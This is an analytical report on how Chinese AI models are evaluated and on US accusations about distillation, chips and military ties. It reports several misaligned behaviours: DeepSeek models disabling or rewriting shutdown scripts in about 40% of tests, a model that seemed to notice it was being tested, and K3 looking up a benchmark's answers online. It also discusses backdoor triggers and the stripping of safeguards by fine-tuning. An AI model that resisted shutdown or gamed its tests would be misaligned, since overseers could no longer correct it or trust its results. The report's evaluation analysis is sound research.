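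### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the most complete outside grading that includes Chinese developers. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades into an overall score from 0 to 4.3.

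The table gives the overall scores and three of the six area grades. Moonshot was not in the index.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
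| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than the US company xAI and the French company Mistral, so nationality doesn't fully explain the ranking. But all three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and the use of outside testers. The institute found no published cyber risk assessment for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

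Z.ai and Alibaba came much closer to the US leaders on current harms, scoring one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This area includes outside benchmark results, which don't depend on what a company writes about itself. This suggests that missing documents account for part of the Chinese companies' low scores. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the current-harms grade also covers privacy, watermarks, military use and past incidents.

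Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than the other two, but its overall score was only 0.01 higher than Alibaba's.

The overall score is a poor guide to cyber safety. Risk assessment is one of six areas, and testing for dangerous abilities is one of six indicators in that area. If every indicator in the area had equal weight, those tests would make up about 3% of the overall score, and they cover biology, AI research and other risks as well as hacking. The score also includes whistleblower protection and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. These may be worth measuring, but readers can learn little from them about how a company handles a model that can write exploits.

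Some grades are also out of date. DeepSeek received a failing grade for safety frameworks partly because it had published none by June. Its December policy addresses that criticism, although the reviewers might still mark it down because its records are internal and it lacks independent oversight.

### How many Chinese releases come with safety results

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

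The count covers all four Chinese developers in the comparison above, including Moonshot. But it treats every release alike, so a minor model from 2021 counts as much as a new flagship that can attack networks. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. China Economic Review gives no matching figure for US companies, so the 3.6% is hard to interpret. A count of flagship models since 2025, using the same method for both countries, would be more useful.

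Even with these problems, nine releases with results at launch is very few for nine large developers over more than five years. This supports the index's finding that publishing safety results has not been normal practice in China.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese companies must satisfy regulators even if they publish little about safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese law, they must register algorithms with the authorities, assess a service's security before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Their models must also refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and, in some cases, criminal charges.

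These rules have more force than a voluntary safety framework, but they weren't written for models that can break into networks. The institute found no binding national rule and no national technical standard that explicitly covered the risks of the most advanced models or specified how companies should assess them. Shenzhen requires an advance assessment of high-risk AI, but that local rule doesn't apply to the main models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba because those companies are based elsewhere.

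Chinese technical standards are often officially voluntary, but companies have to follow them in practice. For example, GB/T 45654-2025, a standard on basic security for generative AI, explains how to carry out the assessment that the binding rules require. Regulators use it to judge whether a company has complied with those rules, so a company that ignores it may be found to have broken them.

A draft standard from Shanghai comes closest to covering what CAISI and AISI test. It would have evaluators check how much a model helps people write malicious code, crack passwords, exploit software flaws, send phishing emails and deceive victims in other ways. Their report would have to describe the methods, analyse wrong results and suggest improvements. The draft is not binding, but companies may follow it early because drafts often indicate what regulators will want.

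The national *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is also non-binding guidance. It recommends regular safety tests and developer checks for loss of control. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building an official benchmark for large models in July 2026. The concerns behind the benchmark include data leaks and false answers, so it may not measure offensive cyber skills in much depth.

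The institute gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for signing voluntary safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". One pledge the index tracks, from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, commits companies to developing frameworks for severe risks, and signing it is weak evidence of safety work unless the company has also produced the framework.

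State laws in the US explain part of the difference between what US and Chinese companies publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Some of these laws were in force by mid-2026 and others were due to take effect. A US company may therefore publish a risk assessment partly because the law requires it. Chinese law also requires security assessments, but no binding national rule requires those assessments to cover catastrophic risks, and companies' filings with regulators aren't public.

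### Tests by Chinese evaluators

Chinese researchers have developed more specific rules than the government's. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework in July 2025. In the framework, a red line marks an intolerable risk and a yellow line gives an earlier warning. Models below the yellow line are suitable for routine use, those between the lines need stronger safeguards, and those over the red line should not go ahead. DeepSeek's policy draws on the red-line categories in the framework's second version.

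Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory used challenges in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering to assess whether a model could help a human attacker. To assess whether a model could carry out an attack alone, it looked at the whole sequence from exploring a target to acting on it. No model it tested crossed even the yellow line for cyber.

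That result is now mainly of historical interest because the laboratory tested models that predate Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and the other 2026 models. The laboratory's February 2026 update, also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, its benchmark for autonomous attacks. It also introduced a system in which an attacking AI and a defending AI work against each other to find and repair flaws.

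Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four risk areas, including cyber offence. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that one-off outside tests don't show change over time. Regular tests of Chinese and US models by a Chinese organisation would also help answer the suspicion that CAISI chooses tests that favour US companies.

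The clearest recent figures from Chinese evaluators concern control of AI agents rather than hacking. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia found in November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. The difference supports DeepSeek's decision to test models without those safeguards before publishing weights.

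Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with core members from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several other tests.

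Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, while Concordia tested a model without safeguards, so their results of 39% and 40% aren't comparable. The two groups probably also used different tasks and warnings. Fangcun noted that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, so its results carry more weight than a developer's own report. But without early access, the group couldn't test the new version before its release on 17 October. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the findings.

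### How fair the comparison is

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method can't easily distinguish a company that does little on safety from one that reports little. Foreign reviewers may also miss documents in Chinese or misunderstand how Chinese companies deal with regulators. The institute tried to reduce this problem by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law and including Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China, among the seven reviewers. These steps help reviewers understand the rules, but reviewers still can't see what a company has told a regulator in private.

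Some practices also make less sense for open-weight models. Moonshot can't report on misuse of K3.1 Pro when people run private copies. The index also scores companies on whether they stop users from training away a model's safeguards, which a developer can't guarantee for a downloaded copy. A closed developer can score well on these measures simply because it keeps control of the model.

When developers publish a model's weights, outsiders can check things that no safety document can prove, though only after the release. Developers get little credit for this in gradings based on documents.

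US companies' documents also deserve caution. Developers choose which tests to describe, and the institute has to assume their official reports are truthful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which may make those testers less independent. The institute found almost no fully independent review of any company's safety tests. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index covered.

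Still, outsiders can test the claims in a detailed report. If OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 can't produce complete exploits for well-protected software, a researcher can show that the company was wrong by getting the model to produce one. Outsiders can't find the mistakes in an unpublished assessment, however good it may be. Private filings may show that Chinese companies do more than their low grades suggest, but they can't justify trusting a particular model.

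Early access for outside testers is the most important gap, because neither language nor open weights explains it. The case for early testing is stronger for open-weight models, since developers can't withdraw them once they are released, as AISI notes. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service for about 12 days before it published the weights. In that time, an outside tester given a version without filters or usage limits could have run a network test and reported the result while Moonshot could still act on it.

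A Chinese company may not want to give an unreleased model to CAISI, which works under US government instructions that describe Chinese models as an adversary's. It could instead give the model to Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Fangcun and let them publish their findings.

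## The congressional report and claims that model tests cannot settle

Early access would let outsiders measure a Chinese model's capabilities before its release, but it would not settle some of the most serious accusations against Chinese developers, which concern how they built their models and whom they work with. A US congressional report of 20 November 2026 collects many of these accusations, along with others that a laboratory could check in days.

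### The House report

*Beijing's AI Playbook* comes from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. The select committee's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into the origin, data and training of the Chinese models that American companies use. When the chairmen launched the inquiry in April, they already cited concern about "unauthorized model distillation and other illicit techniques", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

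The chairmen list their evidence in a foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the report. They obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted US AI developers, held closed-door meetings with agencies and academics, and received classified briefings. The 50-page report ends with a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether the chairmen have stronger evidence than they published.

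The report has five main findings:

1. American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. The models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
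4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.
5. The risks are growing, and the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

The first finding has the strongest evidence, because much of it comes from the companies themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made non-trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as use costing at least $5,000. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, a fact that became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

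*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains.

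Outsiders can check some of the report's claims about capability and safeguards. One is that someone cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model, evidently GLM-5.3, from about 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. Anyone with the weights and a few thousand dollars could try to reproduce the result.

The chairmen also write that Chinese models can no longer be safely assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an unnamed US developer, presumably Anthropic, which found in September that Zhipu's model could write complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. This evidence suggests a lag of about five months, only about a month less than the figure they reject and within AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

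### Distillation

The accusation against Moonshot grew more specific during 2026. In February, Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that it said came through hundreds of fake accounts, DW reported. On 22 July, six days after K3's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models. He did not explain how the government knew this, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

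In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling US AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 US models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly distilled for Kimi K2 and K3. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

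According to the advisory, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, operators spread requests over fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. In some prompts, they asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because the provider hides the original reasoning. These details make the accusation more credible, but neither news outlet describes published logs or training records that would let outsiders confirm it.

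A US provider has much better evidence than outsiders do, but must still interpret it. Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. That averages about 27 interactions per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The case therefore depends on patterns that connect the accounts, such as shared payment details or similar prompts, which only the provider can see. According to Lawfare, Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists also use the proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests to Claude come from, so traffic from such a proxy doesn't by itself identify a laboratory.

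The timing of the Fable 5 accusation is tight but possible. The US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Fable 5 on 12 June, days after its release, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 about five weeks later. That is probably too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but a developer could use a few weeks' worth of Fable 5's answers in post-training, and proxies could have kept providing access after the ban. The agencies also say that Moonshot had collected answers from older US models since mid-2025.

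Moonshot reports on its information page for K3 how often Fable 5 fell back on one coding benchmark, so the company had probably run the model itself. That would show that Moonshot had access to Fable, but developers also test rivals' models for ordinary comparisons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. This fits Kratsios's accusation, but it doesn't prove that the models' answers were used to train K3.

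Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July, and none of the six companies responded to requests about the advisory. In Beijing's fullest reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between US and Chinese releases. It added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no evidence for this either. The short interval is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable 5, but not to the claims about older models.

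The chairmen assign the Chinese government a more direct role than the agencies do. The agencies concluded that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop describes Beijing's role as tacit encouragement without direction. The chairmen write in their foreword that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

To verify the accusation against Moonshot, an independent examiner would need Anthropic's logs and Moonshot's training data. Finding the same unusual prompts and answers in both would be close to proof. Testing the finished model can't replace this comparison, because if K3 solves a problem in Claude's style, it may have learned the style from Claude's answers, from web pages that quote Claude, or from similar human writing.

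The agencies suggest that US providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could make a better test possible, because a provider that kept a record of harmless alterations could look for them in later models. Finding several would be good evidence that its answers had reached the training data, though possibly through a reseller. It would not show how much those answers had improved the model. The Next Web points out that customers whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it.

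Tests can also check predictions about how distillation affects a model. Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did well on cyber ranges that AISI had only recently introduced, so its hacking skill isn't just memorized from old benchmarks. This is useful to defenders, but it doesn't show where the skill came from.

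Where a model's skill came from may matter a great deal for policy. The administration supports open-weight models in general but accuses Moonshot of copying, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could become the basis for action against Chinese companies. Such action would depend on the copying accusation, which is the part of the case that outsiders are least able to check.

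### Banned chips

In the same July post, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export rules keep from Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, he alleged that Moonshot had either newly acquired the servers or accessed them through Thailand, but according to Quartz (2026), he alleged that it had acquired them in Thailand. Smuggling servers into China, buying them abroad and renting time on someone else's may break different rules, or none.

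CyberScoop describes no purchase records or other documents behind the accusation. An earlier investigation, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), gives it some support. Pearson's *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (2026) reports that the committee accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to obtain restricted chips. But smuggling elsewhere in the industry doesn't show which chips trained K3. The Commerce Ministry's July statement rejects the accusation of stealing intellectual property and doesn't mention chips.

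K3 offers almost no evidence of which chips were used to train it. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a great deal of computing, but a larger number of older chips running for longer could supply it. The format of the weights may suit one type of chip, but a developer can convert them after training. Useful evidence would come from server serial numbers, export and customs papers, and the customer records of data centres in Thailand. Moonshot could also let an auditor see its computing contracts.

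Model tests can't confirm what a developer says about its training costs either. DeepSeek became famous partly for a reported training cost of $5.6 million. The three agencies say this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Checking the figure would require DeepSeek's financial records, because two models can perform equally well even if one cost far more to train.

### Military and state ties

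The committees found several Chinese military procurement notices that name commercial models. The table follows IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | Models named | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Running on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work on servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
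| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range supporting "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

These notices are good evidence that the military wants to use the models, including for training in cyberattacks, but weak evidence that the developers help it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they use Chinese models without paying a Chinese developer or signing a commercial agreement with one, and the Chinese army could do the same. The notices describe what the military wanted to buy, and the committees pointed to no actual military operation that used DeepSeek.

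The report's annex on Zhipu alleges a closer connection. The committees say that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. The visits as described could have been for routine sales meetings or for a joint project to develop attack tools. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny reports a reply from Zhipu.

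According to Seyfferth (2026) on the German site Dr. Web, Bloomberg reported in October that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. Shared research funding can lead to a lasting relationship, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has any military purpose.

An earlier Select Committee report claimed that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government lists as a Chinese military company (summarised in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*). The claim concerns DeepSeek's own service, not downloaded copies of its models. Network specialists could partly check it by following the traffic from the app, but they couldn't see what happens to the data on DeepSeek's servers.

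State-backed hackers seem to use Chinese models. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) recounts that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for scouting and malware development. The House chairmen cite public reports that a similar tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, was used in a series of break-ins at South Korean banks this autumn. This is better evidence about real attacks than reports that name no model. Still, the firm Dream could not determine which model hackers had used against Taiwanese government systems in July. None of these cases shows that DeepSeek knew of the attacks, because anyone can run its models.

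Verifying a tie to the military would require contracts, payments, staff records or an account of what happened at the meetings. Some of this may be in the classified annex. Talking directly to the companies has also become harder. Chinese technology firms refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip in July, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*.

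### Hidden behaviour

The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Testers can examine this claim, unlike those about chips or meetings, because it concerns the models' behaviour. They can give a model the same programming task many times, change only the description of the customer, and count the security flaws in the code.

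Such a test needs a large sample. If a model wrote insecure code for 20% of ordinary requests and 30% of requests that mention a sensitive topic, testers would need almost 300 requests of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary coding benchmark would probably miss it, because few benchmarks mention politics and most check only whether the code works.

A difference would not show that the developer intended it. Training a model to avoid a subject may unintentionally make all its answers on that subject worse, including code, and a deliberate attempt to harm certain customers could produce the same results. Investigators would need the training data or the developer's internal messages to tell which had happened. The flaws are equally dangerous to a company that uses the code in either case, and the company can check code from any model with separate security tools.

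A deliberately hidden behaviour is much harder to find. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then insert a flaw into the code it writes. Suppose testers send 10,000 ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. By the calculation that gave K3's upper limit for ACE, the true rate of bad behaviour is then below about 0.04%:

$$1-0.025^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.00037$$

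But this limit holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. If the trigger never occurs in such prompts, the model would pass no matter how many of them the testers sent. The testers also cannot try every phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 30 billion years.

A single successful run is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but testing cannot rule out a hidden behaviour, however many runs are clean. K3, for example, completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones once, which established that it could do so under those conditions.

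### What access to the weights adds

The weights help more with hidden behaviour than with any of the other claims. Testers who have them can calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the model's answer, which lets them search for triggers far more efficiently than by guessing. They can also examine the model's internal activity, compare it across harmless and suspicious prompts, and check whether further training brings out previously unseen behaviour.

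None of these methods can produce a full list of the model's behaviours, because the numbers have no labels and researchers understand only some of the patterns in them. Finding a trigger is valuable, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place.

Comparing weights can sometimes show where a model came from, but it can't settle the distillation dispute. If a company takes Kimi's weights and adjusts them, most of the numbers will still resemble the originals, so anyone with both files can see the relationship. A model distilled from Claude would be trained on Claude's answers and would not inherit its weights. Anthropic also doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders have nothing to compare.

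Closed models are even harder for outsiders to check. The provider of Qwen4-Max or a closed US model could give different customers different versions, and the customers would have trouble noticing. The chairmen's warning about behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss therefore applies to all models, although the chairmen have particular reasons to distrust Chinese developers.

### How independent the testers are

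The best-known tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department promotes US AI companies and has added Zhipu to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so CAISI is in an awkward position when it measures how capable and dangerous Zhipu's models are.

It is not obvious which way this would bias CAISI's results. Officials who want to promote American AI would prefer findings that Chinese models are weak, while those who want to restrict Chinese models would prefer findings that they are dangerous. The joint K3 assessment contained findings that either group could quote. The department's interests also don't always match those of US companies, since its June order stopped Anthropic from offering its best models to foreign customers.

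CAISI's published work gives more direct reasons for trust. Its benchmark choices are open to the objections raised about the V4 evaluation, but it explains its scoring and has reported results that favour a Chinese model, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment also includes 95% confidence intervals and the limits of its safeguard tests. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the public benchmarks.

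AISI's part in the K3 assessment also adds credibility, because the British institute answers to a different government and built the range itself. In December it found K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, a result that a tester trying to exaggerate the US lead would be unlikely to report. But AISI is not neutral between the US and China, because Britain is a close US ally and AISI depends on US developers for early access to their models.

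Political pressure might affect which assessments CAISI publishes more than it affects the numbers in a finished report. In an August letter, Khanna asked about press reports that someone had blocked CAISI's model assessments. Careful methods can't make up for unpublished results, but a fixed public schedule of tests, with an explanation for each missing one, would make such gaps easier to notice.

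Independence matters even more for the claims about distillation, chips and military ties, because other researchers can't repeat the work. Those claims come mostly from US companies that compete with the accused developers and from US agencies that keep their sources secret. The accused companies have mostly not answered. The claims may still be true, and three agencies have named particular models, which is more than rumour. But readers have to judge the claims by the record of the people making them, which is a weaker basis than a test anyone can run.

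### Proposals for rapid assessments

Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny mentions a deadline in the chairmen's call to evaluate Chinese models systematically. *Red Lines*, a June report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

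CNAS (2026) argues for judging these models by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". Rapid change supports that argument and the case for quick assessments. *Red Lines* described DeepSeek's R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking as needing human guidance for complex, multi-step exploits. About a month later, Moonshot released K3, which completed a whole simulated network attack by itself.

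Three days would still be very tight. CAISI published its V4 evaluation and its joint assessment of K3 about a week after each model appeared, and the K3 assessment covered only a few tests. Jailbreaks and known hijacking attacks are quick to run, but cyber ranges are slower. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to succeed on Zero Energy, which would leave little time in a 72-hour window to fix a faulty set-up and start again. Searching for hidden triggers could take months. A 72-hour report would therefore have to be a first warning that clearly lists the unfinished tests, with an updated version later.

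The deadline's starting point may matter more than its length. If the 72 hours had begun when Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro on its own service, the company could have held the weights back after reading the assessment. An assessment due 72 hours after the weights were published would have helped only the defenders.

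## Why testers get different results for the same models

Tests that anyone can inspect may still seem to contradict each other. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported on 26 October that the commercial tester Artificial Analysis had ranked a DeepSeek model second overall on cybersecurity, with a 57% success rate, and first among open-weight models. But in May CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, and in July AISI had found it worse than Sonnet 4.5 at attacking a simulated network.

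### What the DeepSeek ranking measures

The tests covered different models. CAISI and AISI tested V4-Pro, which DeepSeek previewed in April. The ranked model was V4.1-Flash-1017, which Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists as an October release with 552 billion parameters.

The tasks were different too. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index in September to help organisations choose models for defending their own software. The model receives a program's source code and has to find flaws, confirm them and repair them. It never has to build a working exploit. The index combines three benchmarks:

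- **CWE-Bench-AA** has 120 private tasks. The model audits a real open-source project for a flaw in a described area, then repairs it without breaking anything legitimate.
- **DeepsecBench-AA**, also private, compares the flaws a model reports in application code with those that experts have confirmed.
- **CyberGym-E2E-AA** has 131 tasks, one per software project. The model must find, reproduce and repair a memory flaw.

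None of the three is among CAISI's or AISI's tests. The skills overlap somewhat, since AISI's narrow tasks include vulnerability research. But in CAISI's cyber benchmarks a model has to capture flags or exploit a flaw it has been given, and in AISI's ranges it has to move through a network. A model could be excellent at reading source code and still fail partway through a network attack.

Other models' safeguards may also have raised DeepSeek's rank. Artificial Analysis charts "safety blocks" alongside successes, so safeguards evidently stopped some models on some tasks. If a blocked task counts as a failure, US models with strict filters will rank lower than their capabilities warrant. CAISI avoided this problem by switching such filters off.

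Still, V4.1-Flash has done well on both attack and defense tasks. On Moonshot's exploit-writing test, it scored slightly higher than the released K3.1 Pro. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests models on 100 private web and API targets without giving them source code or hints. V4.1-Flash solved 21, one fewer than the leader, Anthropic's Opus 5. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) reports that the model gained code execution on all 11 of the security company Enclave's vulnerable targets, at a total cost of $4.65.

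Moonshot competes with DeepSeek, BB Arena sells training material for AI security, and Enclave is a security vendor, so each result deserves some caution. But the results agree well enough to suggest that DeepSeek improved a great deal between April and October. None of these tests measures how far V4.1-Flash would get on one of AISI's long network attacks.

### Tasks and scoring

Even tests of attack skills can rank the same models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol led AISI's results on The Last Ones in July, but it solved only 12 of BB Arena's targets, the same number as K3.1 Pro. It may be worse at web attacks than at attacks on company networks, or its safeguards may have lowered its score.

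General ability doesn't reliably predict cyber performance either. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to 박, and V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 45, but V4.1-Flash solved nine more targets than K3.1 Pro on BB Arena. In a sample this small, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time, but the result still doesn't reflect K3.1 Pro's ten-point lead on the general index.

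Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also disagreed about which open-weight model was best at cyber. On 23 October, three days before 박's article, Mantell and Stewart (2026) named Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure exploit construction. Artificial Analysis leaves exploit construction out. V4.1-Flash-1017 was also less than a week old, so Epoch may not have had enough scores to rank it.

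Testers can disagree about what counts as success even when a model gets a perfect score. Tsarimi checked the commands behind V4.1-Flash's 11 successes and found that six followed the attack path Enclave had planned, while five used an unexpected route. The right count is 11 if the test is meant to measure whether the model can break in by any route, but six if each target is meant to test a particular technique. A grader that checks only the outcome can't distinguish planned routes from unexpected ones.

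Enclave included four targets with the flaws repaired, and the model broke into none of them. This gives some assurance that the model wasn't just exploiting a fault common to all the targets. But the sample is small. By the same calculation as for the range results, 11 successes out of 11 targets are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

In August 2026, K3 obtained a public benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, as Constantin reported.

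### Public tasks and training data

A model may also do well on public tasks because it was trained on them or on close copies. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 look like an example. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, four points below CAISI's earlier score for Opus 4.6. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. CAISI used the private result to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability.

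GLM-5.2 may have memorised public tasks, but the same table contains a similar reversal between two US models. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified and trailed it by 17 on PortBench. As with V4's results, either memorisation or a real difference in skill could explain this. Comparing old and new tasks of the same kind would test for memorisation better than comparing two different benchmarks.

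Even this imperfect check isn't possible for cyber in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, because both of its current cyber capability benchmarks are public. But AISI uses its own narrow tasks and ranges, so it is useful that both testers found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. If memorised public tasks had greatly raised GLM-5.2's CAISI score, the model should have done noticeably worse on AISI's tasks.

V4.1-Flash's results are also hard to attribute to memorised tasks, because BB Arena's targets and two of the three benchmarks in the Cyber Index are private.

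### Token limits

CAISI and AISI both limit how much text a model may use, but their limits are not comparable. CAISI allows one million weighted tokens per challenge on CTF-Archive-Diamond and heavily discounts text the agent rereads. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks and mentions no discount.

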